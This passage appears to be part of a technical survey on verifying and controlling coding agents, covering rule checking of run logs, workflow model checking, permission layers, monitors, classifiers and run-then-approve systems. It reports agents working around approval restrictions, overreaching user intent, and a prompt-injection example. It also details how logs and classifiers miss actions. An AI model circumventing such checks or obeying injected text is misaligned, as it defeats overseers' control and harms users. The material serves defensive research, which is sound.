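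The last column shows how a program can check the rule without looking ahead. Any formula in this logic translates into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one event at a time and accepts exactly the runs that satisfy the formula. For the rule on tests, the automaton is the one-bit monitor that can hold back a pull request, plus a third state. The bit's two values are the states "waiting" and "clear", and the third state is "violated", which the automaton never leaves once it enters.

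Writing the rule down also exposes choices that the English sentence hides. The run edit, pass, fail, pr satisfies the formula even though the most recent test run failed, which could happen with an unreliable test. If the team wants the latest result to count, a failure must have the same effect as an edit:

G((edit ∨ fail) → (¬pr W pass)).

For the rule on schema changes, the formula has to say which change a person approved. Otherwise one approval at the start would cover every later change. Elkoussy and Perez add variables for this purpose. With *m* ranging over the schema changes in the run, the rule becomes

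∀m: ¬apply(m) W approve(m).

Their checker collects the values of *m* from the log and evaluates the formula for each.

Some rules can be judged only when the run is over. For example, "The agent must eventually delete every test database it creates" is written G(create → F delete), and an agent that hasn't deleted a database halfway through a run may still do so. Elkoussy and Perez check such rules after the run finishes.

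A run can satisfy a rule trivially, just as an empty table satisfied the earlier postcondition. An agent that does nothing keeps all three repository rules. Elkoussy and Perez found this problem with a rule that every identifier, file path and number in an agent's answer must occur in the output of some tool. When they told models to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse, more answers satisfied the rule, but for the larger models most of the additional passing answers were refusals, which contain nothing to check.

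In the main experiment, seven models carried out multi-step procedures with artificial arithmetic tools. Every model did worst on rules about the overall order of tool calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right final answer in 94 per cent of runs but passed 15 per cent of these ordering checks. The checks for each task came from a single reference run, so some violations may have been harmless changes of order. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a model followed the required procedure because its answer was right.

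Rules can also describe unproductive behaviour. *SWE-Trail* (2026), a system for collecting training data, has a rule that matches when an agent has not validated its latest edit and at least three of its last ten actions were reads or searches. The system then asks the agent for eight possible next actions. On one task where five earlier attempts had failed, four of five new attempts succeeded, though a single task is weak evidence.

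A formula about one run cannot express some properties. Checking whether a password influenced the pull request requires comparing two runs, because the answer depends on what the agent would have written if the password had been different. The measure of selective reporting that Gunsilius and colleagues use requires many runs.

### When the log is incomplete or wrong

If the log of the violating run lacks the second edit, the checker receives edit, pass, pr and reports that the agent kept the rule. The same happens if the labelling program labels that edit as a read. Such errors can also cause false alarms. If an agent reruns the tests after its second edit and the log omits that rerun, the checker reports a violation that never took place.

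An agent can edit a file with a shell command instead of the editor tool, so a program that looks only for editor calls can miss changes. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes the opposite problem, where a recorder that watches only the shell misses reads and edits made with the agent's built-in tools. The paper's recorder monitors both the shell and the built-in tools, and also takes a snapshot of the files before and after each run.

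Scripts can hide much more. In an example from *AgentSpy* (2026), the agent is instructed to run a script to refresh a cache. The trajectory records one command that finished without an error, while the operating system's log records what the malicious script did. A script like this could connect to the production database without the connection appearing in the trajectory. *AgentSight* (2025) points out that operating-system logs lack the context needed to tell a harmless task from a malicious one. That matters little for the production rule, since any connection breaks it, whatever the purpose.

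If a developer corrects a line in the agent's working copy after the tests pass and before the agent opens the pull request, the agent's log won't contain the edit, and the final code will be untested. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), which applies temporal rules during a run, explicitly assumes that no other process changes the state of the tools. That assumption can't be relied on when an agent shares files with a developer. A more robust check would compute a fingerprint of all the files at each passing test run and compare the latest fingerprint with that of the files in the pull request, which would catch an untested edit no matter who made it.

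Teams can also test whether a log is complete. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) replays the recorded edits on the original files and compares the result with the patch the agent submitted. The two matched exactly for 96.7 per cent of trajectories on SWE-bench Verified. A mismatch suggests an edit is missing from the log, but the comparison cannot detect a missing edit that the agent later undid.

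Even a complete log needs correct labels. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) explains that an agent may create a test file to reproduce a bug or to validate a fix, and the command looks the same in both cases. A rule that requires agents to reproduce a bug before fixing it can't be checked unless the labels distinguish the two. For the rule on tests, a *pass* label can mislead because a command can succeed after running only one of the forty test files, so the labelling program has to check which tests ran.

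### Checking 823 rules from 12 projects

Real projects have far more than three rules. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-CC, a benchmark that tests whether agents follow the rules of the 12 Python projects behind SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 5 extracted 1,759 rules from the projects' contributor documentation. The researchers kept the 823 that were mandatory, applied to the agent's own work and had results a program could check. The rules differ greatly between projects. For example, Django requires an issue number in commit messages, while Flask prohibits one.

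Claude Opus 5 then turned each rule into a short program with two parts. The precondition selects whatever the rule applies to, and the postcondition checks each selected item. For instance, SymPy limits the first line of a commit message to 71 characters. The precondition selects every commit the agent made, and the postcondition checks that the first line of each message is within the limit. If the agent made no commit, the rule doesn't apply. If the evidence is missing, the checker gives no verdict.

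Of the 823 checkers, 294 can determine exactly whether a rule was followed, and the other 529 rely on a visible clue. For example, Django's rule is to write commit messages in the past tense, so its checker looks for a verb that ends in "-ed" or appears in a list of 118 irregular forms. The checker matched a human reader's judgement on 99.6 per cent of 3,661 commits. Using only the exact checkers changed the compliance rates by at most 4.7 percentage points.

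The researchers ran four models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5) in two harnesses on 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The agents had to fix the bug, prepare commits and write the text of a pull request. In the basic setting, they received a link to the project's documentation and an instruction to read it. They fixed the bug in roughly 75 to 94 per cent of runs, depending on the model and harness, but broke 43.1 per cent of the applicable rules.

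Most of the rules concern documentation, code style and tests, so this figure doesn't mean that agents did something dangerous in almost half of all cases. The agents did worst on rules about AI-assisted contributions, such as disclosing which AI tools they had used. The paper's counts by category imply that these 37 rules account for about 39 per cent of all violations, and that without them the agents would have broken about a third of the applicable rules. Some of these violations were also unavoidable. Eighteen checkers, most of them for rules about AI-assisted contributions, concern a human contributor, who may have to certify that they have read and understood the change. An agent working alone can't truthfully provide that certification.

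In the runs that fixed the bug, 50.3 per cent of the violations occurred before the final commit and were visible only in the trajectory. One example is committing without first running the test suite. However, only 73 of the 823 checkers need a record of the run, and the paper's definition of this group of violations includes breaking rules about disclosing how the work was produced. Missing disclosures therefore probably make up a good part of the 50.3 per cent.

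In the second setting, the agents received a local file that listed the rules. Compliance rose by 8.75 percentage points on average, and the share of bugs they fixed hardly changed. The gain was 15.8 points for GPT-5.6 Luna in one harness but only 1.0 for Kimi K2.5. Part of the explanation is that agents with only a link tried to open the documentation in 28.9 per cent of runs and obtained any rules in 12.6 per cent. The effect varied by subject, as the results for the OpenHands harness show:

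| Subject of the rules | Number of rules | Compliance with a link | Compliance with a file of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits and version control | 40 | 63.4% | 90.1% |
| Pull requests and releases | 57 | 39.6% | 58.9% |
| Code quality | 35 | 41.5% | 54.4% |
| AI-assisted contributions | 37 | 20.6% | 30.7% |
| Tests | 160 | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Language and framework style | 163 | 84.2% | 85.9% |
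| Documentation | 224 | 62.2% | 62.6% |
| Specialised changes | 107 | 72.8% | 69.3% |

The file helped most with local conventions that a model can't guess, such as the form of a commit message. It made little difference to code style, which models mostly get right without it. Even when given the rules, agents broke about a third of those that applied. The study did not include the models that lead FrontierCode 2.0, and those models may do better.

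A model wrote the checkers, so Dang and colleagues had two experienced software engineers independently examine 150 of them. Neither engineer maintains any of the projects. They agreed on 94.0 per cent of their verdicts and accepted an estimated 87.2 per cent of the checkers, adjusted for project size, so about one checker in eight is probably wrong. The disagreements mostly concerned overly broad preconditions, which can make an agent appear to break a rule that didn't apply. The researchers did not correct or remove the rejected checkers.

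The compliance rate also leaves out rules for which the checkers gave no verdict. For example, checking whether a new test fails on the old code requires running it there, and the stored runs don't include that result. In the code-quality category, the checkers reached a verdict in only 27 per cent of the cases where a rule applied.

An agent can also improve its rate by doing less. A one-line commit with no pull request text triggers six rules and satisfies all of them, so it scores 100 per cent. A submission with a full description and release notes triggers 24 rules and satisfies 23, so it scores 96 per cent. Dang and colleagues therefore also report how many rules each run triggered.

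### Checking a workflow before the agent runs

Checking a finished run covers only that run. *Model checking* instead explores every possible run of a finite model of the system and reports any that breaks a rule.

Researchers applied this to autonomous agents long before language models. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) checked agents whose programs contained explicit beliefs, goals and plans, for use in systems such as search-and-rescue robots. The model checker tried all combinations of incoming information and examined the resulting decisions. It could prove, for instance, that whenever a robot believed it had found a trapped person, it would eventually either believe the person was free or intend to free them. The guarantee covered only the robot's decisions and not their effects, since its beliefs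 could be wrong. The method doesn't transfer directly to language models, because it requires beliefs and plans stored in data structures that the checker can read, and a finite set of rules that determines each choice. A language model has neither, and it accepts far too many possible prompts for a checker to try them all.

If the harness fixes the order of steps, a team can still check the workflow around the model. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) treats a workflow as a graph. The nodes are steps, such as model calls, tools and human approvals, and the edges are the permitted transitions between them. The paper's tool combines this graph with the automaton for a rule and searches every reachable pair of a step and an automaton state.

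Suppose the workflow for the sessions job goes from editing to testing, continues to a review if the tests pass, and then opens the pull request. Someone later adds a step after the review that tidies up comments. The search finds this path:

1. Edit: the automaton is waiting.
2. Tests pass: clear.
3. Review: clear.
4. Tidy up, which is an edit: waiting.
5. Open pull request: violated.

Five steps and three automaton states give at most 15 pairs to examine. The tool finds the path even if no agent has ever taken it. The team can then fix the workflow by sending the tidied code back to the tests.

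This search is less useful for the basic loop of a coding agent. The graph has one step for the model, with edges to and from every tool, so it allows any order of events, and the search immediately finds an edit followed by a pull request. A proof can succeed only if the harness restricts the order, for example by withholding the pull request tool until the tests have passed.

The result also depends on an accurate graph. For workflows in LangGraph, a common framework, Agentproof recognises human approval by the word "human" in a step's name. It would treat an approval step called "manager_sign_off" as a model call and raise a false alarm. It would presumably also count a model call named "human_summary" as an approval, which is worse because a missing approval could go unnoticed. Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows they had written themselves, partly to contain known faults,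 so their results don't show how common such faults are in practice.

### Proving that the steps fit together

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and describes what each step of a workflow needs and produces. The system has three layers.

The first layer checks structure and reports an error if a step reads a variable that no earlier step provides. In one example, four parallel searches each save a list of results, but the workflow never passes the lists to the step that should merge them.

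The second layer gives every step a precondition and a postcondition, like those of a function, and uses Lean to check that earlier steps establish each precondition. In another example, each step's instruction makes sense alone, but one step produces text snippets with their sources while the next expects quotations with page numbers and a summary.

To reason about a step that a language model performs, this layer relies on an assumption called *LLMExec*. Let Π be the facts that hold before step *i*, and Π′ those that hold after the model has carried it out:

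Π ⊨ preᵢ ⇒ ∃ Π′ = LLM(stepᵢ, Π) such that Π′ ⊨ postᵢ.

The proof assumes that when the precondition holds, the model can produce a result that satisfies the postcondition, but not that it always will. It therefore shows only that the workflow could succeed if every step goes well. If each of ten steps independently succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the whole workflow succeeds about 60 per cent of the time.

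The third layer checks whether the steps did what they should in an actual run. Lean or a Python program evaluates the postconditions that have an exact definition, and a language model judges the rest. On one Django task, this check traced the failure to a verification step that had accepted the fix even though some tests still failed.

To test whether the second layer is useful, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 40 workflows for fixing bugs. They randomly picked three that passed the check and three that failed it, then ran five models with each on 50 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The models solved 58.3 per cent of the tasks with the workflows that passed and 43.5 per cent with the workflows that failed. When asked to rate the same six workflows, GPT-5.5 gave the failing ones higher scores on average, so the formal check detected something that GPT-5.5 missed when it read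 them.

With three workflows in each group, a single bad one could account for much of the difference. The groups also differed in other ways, such as how well their retry loops worked. A smaller experiment tests the cause more directly. In one failing workflow, the harness ran each step without the conversation from earlier steps, although the instructions referred to it. After the researchers restored that history, the workflow passed the check, and GPT-5.2 solved 62 per cent of the 50 tasks instead of 52 per cent. That is only five more tasks, but the check had identified the fault they repaired.

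A proof that such a workflow always succeeds would need strong assumptions about the model:

- The model's output satisfies the postcondition every time the precondition holds, not just some of the time.
- The conditions express what the instructions mean. In Lean4Agent, a language model writes them from the English text, so all the problems of translating requests into specifications return.
- The model does nothing else that matters during a step. If the review step also has access to the file editor, the model may change the code there, and the graph will still count the step as a review.

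A proof about the order of steps assumes much less. The rule "No path leads from an edit to a pull request without a passing test run" can hold regardless of what the model writes, as long as each step can use only the tools that the graph lists for it. The harness can enforce this restriction, for example by not giving the review step access to the editor.

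## Blocking or undoing actions while the agent works

A harness can withhold the editor during a review step, but a coding agent can hardly do its main work without a shell, and a shell command can do almost anything. Products therefore check each action as the agent proposes it. Protection varies widely among the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied. The simplest limits only the cost and the number of steps, while Codex combines policy rules, a model that reviews approval requests, and a sandbox for three operating systems.

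### The layers that a command meets

Suppose the agent working on the sessions job wants realistic data and proposes a shell command that queries the production database. Claude Code has five layers that could stop it:

| Layer | What the decision depends on | What the layer guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Static rules | The tool's name and the text of the call | A call that matches a deny rule does not run |
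| Hooks | The call, plus anything the team's own program looks up | Only what that program checks correctly |
| Model classifier | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | Nothing, but its error rate is measurable |
| Human prompt | What the person reads and knows | The action waits for an answer |
| Operating-system sandbox | The file and network operations that a shell command attempts | Operations outside the boundary fail |

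Anthropic's documentation describes three kinds of static rule. A deny rule blocks a matching call, an ask rule requires confirmation, and an allow rule lets the call run without a prompt. Claude Code checks them in that order and applies the first match, so an allow rule cannot override a deny rule. Denying the whole shell tool removes it from the model's context, while denying `Bash(rm *)` leaves the shell available and blocks only matching commands. For the sessions job, the team could deny `psql *`, which matches the usual command-line program for PostgreSQL but not a Python script that sends the same query.

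A hook is a program that the team supplies and the harness runs before a tool call. It can check more than the text of the call, such as whether the tests have passed since the last edit. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) uses hooks to block commands and paths associated with known attacks. Few public projects seem to set any limits. Under 1 per cent of the 6,145 agent configuration files in Madatha's sample declared permission limits, compared with 33 per cent of workflow files for GitHub's automation service. The first figure is rough because the search program was fragile and found only 31 genuine cases.

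In Claude Code's auto mode, a model classifier replaces most permission prompts. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), this was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says the classifier checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, but not file reads, searches and edits inside the project. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the classifier's decision, and removes tool output because it may contain hostile instructions.

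Static rules still apply first in auto mode, except for broad rules that allow every shell command or interpreters such as Python. Auto mode sets these aside so that the commands still reach the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 5 per cent of active command-line users allowed every shell command. Another 43 per cent had allow rules for interpreters, which amount to nearly the same thing. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision returns to the human user.

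The sandbox restricts what a command can do, however the command is written. According to guidance from the University of Vermont, Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, but not the built-in tool for reading files. To protect a configuration file containing the production password, the team therefore needs both a deny rule for the reading tool and a sandbox rule for the shell. Anthropic warns that a sandbox must restrict both files and the network. Without network limits, a compromised agent could send private files elsewhere, and without file limits, it could alter system files to regain network access.

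Codex relies first on a sandbox, whose mode determines what a command can do. A separate approval policy determines when Codex must ask for permission. Commands that stay within the sandbox usually run without review. Requests to go beyond it go to the user or, if the user prefers, to a second agent called Auto-review. For its own staff, OpenAI allows Codex to contact expected network destinations, which would not include the production database. It blocks unwanted destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

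OpenAI uses a separate reviewer because training an agent to finish tasks creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. Both OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026 that some of their agents had worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

### What a monitor can enforce by blocking

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) examines monitors that decide on each action before it takes effect. An ideal monitor would let through no run that violates the rule and would never interfere with a run that complies. Ray proves that a monitor with exact information can do both for safety properties it has enough memory to track, and for no other rules.

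The one-bit monitor can enforce the rule on tests, because every violation involves opening the pull request, an action the monitor can block.

A monitor that can only allow or block actions cannot enforce the rule "The agent must eventually delete every test database it creates." Blocking the creation of a database disrupts an agent that would have cleaned up properly, but if the monitor allows it, the agent may stop working without ever deleting the database, leaving no action to block. Ray's own example is a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. A more powerful monitor could hold back the payment until the confirmation arrived, but this wouldn't help with the test database, because the agent needs it for its next step.

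The same argument applies to a guarantee that the agent will finish the task. A monitor can stop an agent from opening an untested pull request, but it can't make the agent write code that passes the tests. A deadline such as "no more than 200 actions without a pull request" is a safety property, but the monitor can enforce it only by halting the agent at action 200.

Many rules also depend on a judgement, such as whether a command goes beyond what the user asked for. The monitor then has two error rates, the share of violations it misses and the share of permitted actions it blocks. Ray shows that the information available to the monitor determines the best possible trade-off between the two. Rewording the prompt or combining judges can't beat that trade-off, though more informative evidence can improve it. The result assumes that blocking an action doesn't change what the agent proposes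 next, but a coding agent usually reads the refusal and tries something else.

### Writing rules for single actions and for their order

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for such monitors. Each rule has a *trigger*, the event that activates it, a *check*, the conditions that must all hold, and an *enforce* part, which determines what happens then. The repository's rule on schema changes could look like this:

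```
rule @approve_schema_change
trigger
    before_action
check
    changes_schema
    !approved_by_person
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

Before each action, the monitor checks whether it would change the schema without approval. If so, the monitor prompts the user. A rule can instead stop the agent, run a specified action, or have the model re-evaluate its plan.

The rule is short because it leaves the difficult checks to `changes_schema` and `approved_by_person`, and someone has to write a program for each. The first might recognise Django's migration command and SQL statements such as CREATE INDEX. If it doesn't recognise a project script that adds the index, the monitor will allow the script even though the rule is correct.

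AgentSpec prevented over 90 per cent of unsafe executions in tests using prompts that cover 25 types of code vulnerability. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules, they caught 87.26 per cent of the risky code. The checks took milliseconds. Neither percentage measures how much harmless code the rules would have blocked.

Agent-C, the system presented in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, specialises in rules about order. One of its examples requires a customer-service agent to authenticate a user before it opens that user's order. Its equivalent for the schema rule would be that before any call that applies migration *m*, there must be an earlier call that asked a person about *m* and received the answer "approved". Agent-C translates the rule into a logical formula and checks it while the model is generating a tool call:

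1. It converts the text generated so far into a proposed tool call.
2. It looks up any facts that the rule needs, such as who owns an order.
3. An SMT solver checks whether the earlier calls followed by this one would violate the rule.
4. If they would, Agent-C goes back and has the model generate a different continuation, with a penalty on the rejected one.
5. This repeats until the call complies or the system reaches a retry limit.

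With open-weight models, Agent-C can intervene after individual tokens and regenerate just one argument. Commercial providers don't reveal the probabilities of all possible tokens, so with their models Agent-C has to resample a larger part of the call. In both cases, a call that fails the check never runs, so the rule holds.

On customer-service tasks, every agent using Agent-C followed the encoded rules in 100 per cent of cases. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed them in 77.4 per cent and GPT-5 in 83.7 per cent. AgentSpec raised the average for open-weight models from 38 to 82 per cent. Agent-C guarantees compliance with the encoded rules as long as nobody else changes the tools' data during the run, so its perfect score mainly confirms that the software works. The score doesn't show that the encoded rules capture the company's policy.

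### Keeping untrusted text away from privileged actions

A rule about order can't prevent hostile text from influencing an action. Suppose someone adds a sentence to a bug report about sessions, telling the agent to post the project's passwords on a public page. This is a *prompt injection*, an instruction planted in material that the agent reads. The model receives it as text, just like the developer's request, and may follow it.

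Information-flow rules label each piece of data, for example as "from the user" or "from an outside source". Anything computed from labelled data inherits the label, and the harness blocks a privileged action if untrusted data determined it. Because the harness can't identify which parts of a model's context influenced an action, these systems keep trusted and untrusted text apart.

CaMeL, for example, has one model write a program using only the user's request. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and returns values for the program to use. The bug report can affect a value, such as the name of a file, but cannot add a step that posts passwords. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each value came from.

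*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) describes another system, APPA, which decides whether each tool call may run and then whether its result may enter the agent's context. APPA can also process untrusted data in a temporary branch with its own context, so that the main agent never reads the original text.

These designs stop nearly all the attacks in a standard test. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) presents TACIT, in which the agent writes its actions as Scala code and a compiler checks it before it runs. Across two models and four simulated workplaces, attackers achieved their goal in 1 of 1,926 trials against TACIT. The number is the same in CaMeL's published results. With TACIT, the agents completed 40 to 69 per cent of users' tasks. With CaMeL, one model completed 74.3 per cent of the travel tasks and the other 1.4 per cent,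 so the restrictions are much harder for some models to work with than for others.

None of the four workplaces involves software development, where the separation is harder to maintain. An agent asked to fix the bug described in an issue has to act on text that a stranger wrote, and an error message from an outside library may be the best guide to its next command. A strict rule would block much of this work.

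### How often an automatic approver is wrong

Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on three sets of actions. The classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. It missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside, and 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Because the last set is so small, the true miss rate for such actions could be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

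The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and flags 8.5 per cent of ordinary calls. A slower stage then reasons about the flagged calls and clears most of them. This reduces unnecessary blocks to 0.4 per cent but raises the miss rate on the 52 real cases from 6.6 to 17 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For instance, someone who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" has not authorised it to overwrite the shared history.

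At a false-block rate of 0.4 per cent, a run with 200 checked calls would have a 55 per cent chance of at least one unnecessary block if errors were independent. Anthropic makes this tolerable by returning the reason for the block to the agent, which can usually find another way. If each false block ended the run, the classifier would be impractical for long tasks. Because the chance of a false block grows with the number of calls, rates per run and per call are not comparable. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a result in which formal monitors caught most attacks but raised an alarm in 29.3 per cent of harmless runs, which may correspond to a much lower rate per action.

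Later tests of auto mode found lower miss rates, but on different material. In Anthropic's August 2026 study, the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 planted dangerous commands (89 per cent), far more than the human testers did. The evaluation company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic gave it more information about the repository. Neither test shows whether the classifier has improved on the 52 real cases. A blatantly dangerous command is probably easier to recognise than overreach by an agent trying to help. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

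### Running a command before approving it

All these approvers decide before the command runs, and its text may not reveal what it will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of an agent that proposes `make clean && make` to remove old build files and compile the project again. The project's Makefile determines what `make clean` does. In one workspace it deletes only the `build` folder, while in another it deletes the source code and the repository's history. An approver that reads only the request and the command receives identical input in both cases, so if it always gives the same answer to the same input, it must be wrong in at least one of them.

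Their system, Caper, runs the command first and decides afterwards whether to keep the result:

1. **Snapshot.** Caper saves the state of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent works.
2. **Traced execution.** The command runs in the container without network access. Caper records the files it touches, the processes it starts and the connections it attempts, and withholds its output from the agent.
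3. **Effects report.** Ordinary software reduces this record to lasting file changes, connection attempts, output and reads of protected files such as credentials. For small text files, the report includes the exact changes.
4. **Decision.** A language model receives the user's task, the conversation so far, the command and the report, and answers "allow" or "block" with a reason.
5. **Commit or rollback.** If the answer is "allow", the new state remains and the agent receives the output. If it is "block", Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

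For `make clean`, the report lists the deleted files, which are build files in one workspace and source files in the other, so the approver can tell the workspaces apart. After step 3, the median report on the main benchmark was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the median record. The approver took about 3 seconds per command, no longer than it did without a report. The sandbox added half a second for an allowed command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one.

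Wu and colleagues tested Caper on two benchmarks. SABER gives an agent working in a project a legitimate request that causes a specific harm, such as leaking a credential or deleting data, if the agent carries it out carelessly. They used the 682 SABER tasks that require only a shell. They built the second benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, from 102 tasks in which the requested tool also secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a harmless version with the same request and command, but with a tool that does only what it should.

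| Approval system | SABER: harmful outcome | SABER: safely completed | YoloFS-Ext: harmful outcome | YoloFS-Ext: safely completed | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| CARE (static rules, with a model for unclear cases) | 15.0% | 47.9% | 69.6% | 15.7% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard (model) | 18.8% | 44.7% | 94.1% | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (model) | 18.6% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 18.6% | 15.7% |
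| Qwen3Guard (model) | 16.0% | 52.1% | 67.6% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS (the agent reviews its own changes) | 21.2% | 54.1% | 35.3% | 22.5% | – |
| Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

Caper had the lowest rate of harm on SABER, at 6.7 per cent, compared with 14.8 to 21.2 per cent for the six other systems. On the second benchmark, Caper blocked one of the 102 harmless twins. Qwen3Guard blocked none of them because it blocked nothing on that benchmark.

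For the auto mode row, the researchers replaced the classifier's model with GPT-5.6 Luna, which Caper also uses. This makes the comparison of methods fairer, but the row doesn't show how auto mode performs as Anthropic ships it. When they installed Caper as a hook in Claude Code, with the same agent and approver model, harm fell from 14.8 to 10.0 per cent on SABER and from 62.7 to 6.9 per cent on YoloFS-Ext.

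A further experiment confirms that the evidence given to Caper's approver accounts for the difference. Without the effects report, harm remained in 17.6 per cent of the YoloFS-Ext tasks, and the approver blocked 61.8 per cent of the harmless twins. When a model predicted the effects from the code, harm fell to 3.9 per cent, but the approver still blocked 61.8 per cent of the twins. With observed effects, harm remained in 7.8 per cent of the tasks, and the approver blocked only 1.0 per cent of the twins. Ray's analysis would lead us to expect this kind of improvement from better information.

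The approver did even better when it received only the command and the report, without the conversation. Harm was 1.0 per cent, and the approver blocked no twins. Anthropic likewise found that its classifier performed worse when it also received the agent's messages and tool output. However, an approver without the conversation can't know what the user asked for. That matters little on YoloFS-Ext, where no user wanted the file destroyed, but it would matter if the agent were testing the sessions job, whose purpose is to delete records.

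SABER's original grader made this kind of mistake by counting any deletion from a database as harm, even the removal of expired rows. Wu and colleagues corrected this and other errors and applied the new grader to every system. Caper had the lowest harm rate with either grader. With the original grader, its rate was 9.0 per cent, while the rates for the other six systems ranged from 16.0 to 23.4 per cent.

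YoloFS also observes file changes, but it leaves the agent to undo them. The agent reversed changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and 3 of those ended in harm. It reversed nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. An independent decision after every command is evidently more reliable than depending on the agent to notice harmful changes.

### Effects that no rollback can reverse

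Restoring a snapshot recovers only the files in the container. If a command sends an email, changes a record on a remote server or reveals a password, the effect happens before the approver reads the report. According to Wu and colleagues, rollback also can't undo processes that the command starts.

Caper avoids most of these problems by disabling the network. If the agent's command tries to reach the production database, the connection fails, and the report lists the attempt and the files the process had read. But some work needs a remote service. Mandl and colleagues point out that such systems often rely on predefined compensating steps, such as a refund for a payment, and that an effect which nothing can compensate may need a check before it happens. Deleting production sessions is such an effect unless the team has a backup, and even with a backup, visitors are logged out until the sessions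 are restored.

Caper covers shell commands but not the harness's own file editor. It also observes only one execution, so a script that behaves differently at night or on another machine may look harmless. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to the system, and each system attempted each task only once.

### Whether the agent still finishes the task

Blocking harmful actions is useful only if some work still gets done. The safe success rate measures both. For *n* runs, let sᵢ be 1 if run *i* completes its task and 0 otherwise, and let vᵢ be 1 if the run contains at least one violation. Then

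safe success rate = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(1 − vᵢ).

Suppose that without a monitor, an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks, 15 of them with a violation, so its safe success rate is 45 per cent. Blocking all 15 violations does not by itself raise this rate, because if the agent gives up each time it is blocked, it still completes only the 45 safe tasks. If it finds a permitted way to complete 10 of the 15, the rate rises to 55 per cent. If the monitor also wrongly stops 5 of the safe runs, the rate falls by 5 points.

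*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found that agents seldom recover after an action is blocked. The agents handled airline reservations and retail orders under rules such as verifying a customer's identity before changing a booking. A second copy of the same model checked each proposed action and returned a criticism if it found a problem. In the retail tasks, the checker intercepted 94.1 per cent of one model's rule-breaking proposals. Yet in most settings, the agents completed under 5 per cent of tasks safely. Checking also more than doubled token use in every setting.

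The study doesn't show that blocking caused the low rates of safe completion, although its result is often used as a warning against relying on blocking. The agents safely completed only 0 to 2.6 per cent of tasks without a checker and 0 to 5.3 per cent with one. The models were small, with 9 and 20 billion parameters, and completed fewer than 30 per cent of tasks even when violations didn't count against them.

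The figure of 94.1 per cent is also hard to interpret, because a strict audit afterwards found that the same model used invented customer or order numbers in 93.7 per cent of retail runs. Both figures can be right only if the audit counted many violations that the checker didn't recognise. The harness accepted the agent's last proposal after three rejections, but this happened in under 1.5 per cent of the checked runs, so it explains little of the discrepancy. Dantas and colleagues note that the finding rests on this one study and needs replication.

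By contrast, Agent-C improved scores on the same customer-service benchmark. Its score counts a task only if the agent completes it and follows the policy, much like the safe success rate. With Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 71.8 to 75.2 per cent, and GPT-5's from 66.1 to 70.6. The two studies encode the rules differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Still, the results suggest that a stronger model with an exact check can recover from a block where a small model with a fallible checker usually can't.

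Blocking can even help an agent succeed. In one case in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), simple checks raised both safety and task success by blocking actions that would have corrupted data the agent needed later. But in *OSGuard* (2026), which tests agents that operate a desktop computer, a guardrail made almost no difference. Safe success remained at 62.2 per cent, while unsafe completions fell from 37.8 to 33.3 per cent. The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that would have succeeded.

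Caper provides the most relevant evidence for coding agents, but its results differ between two benchmarks. On SABER, the share of tasks completed safely fell from 57.4 per cent without approval to 48.6 per cent with Caper, while harm fell by 13 points. The agent declined or paused to ask the user in 19.1 per cent of tasks, up from 9.1. Caper blocked 23.7 per cent of all commands on SABER, but the benchmark has no harmless versions of its tasks, so the number of unnecessary blocks is unknown. On YoloFS-Ext, safe completion rose from 17.6 to 60.8 per cent.

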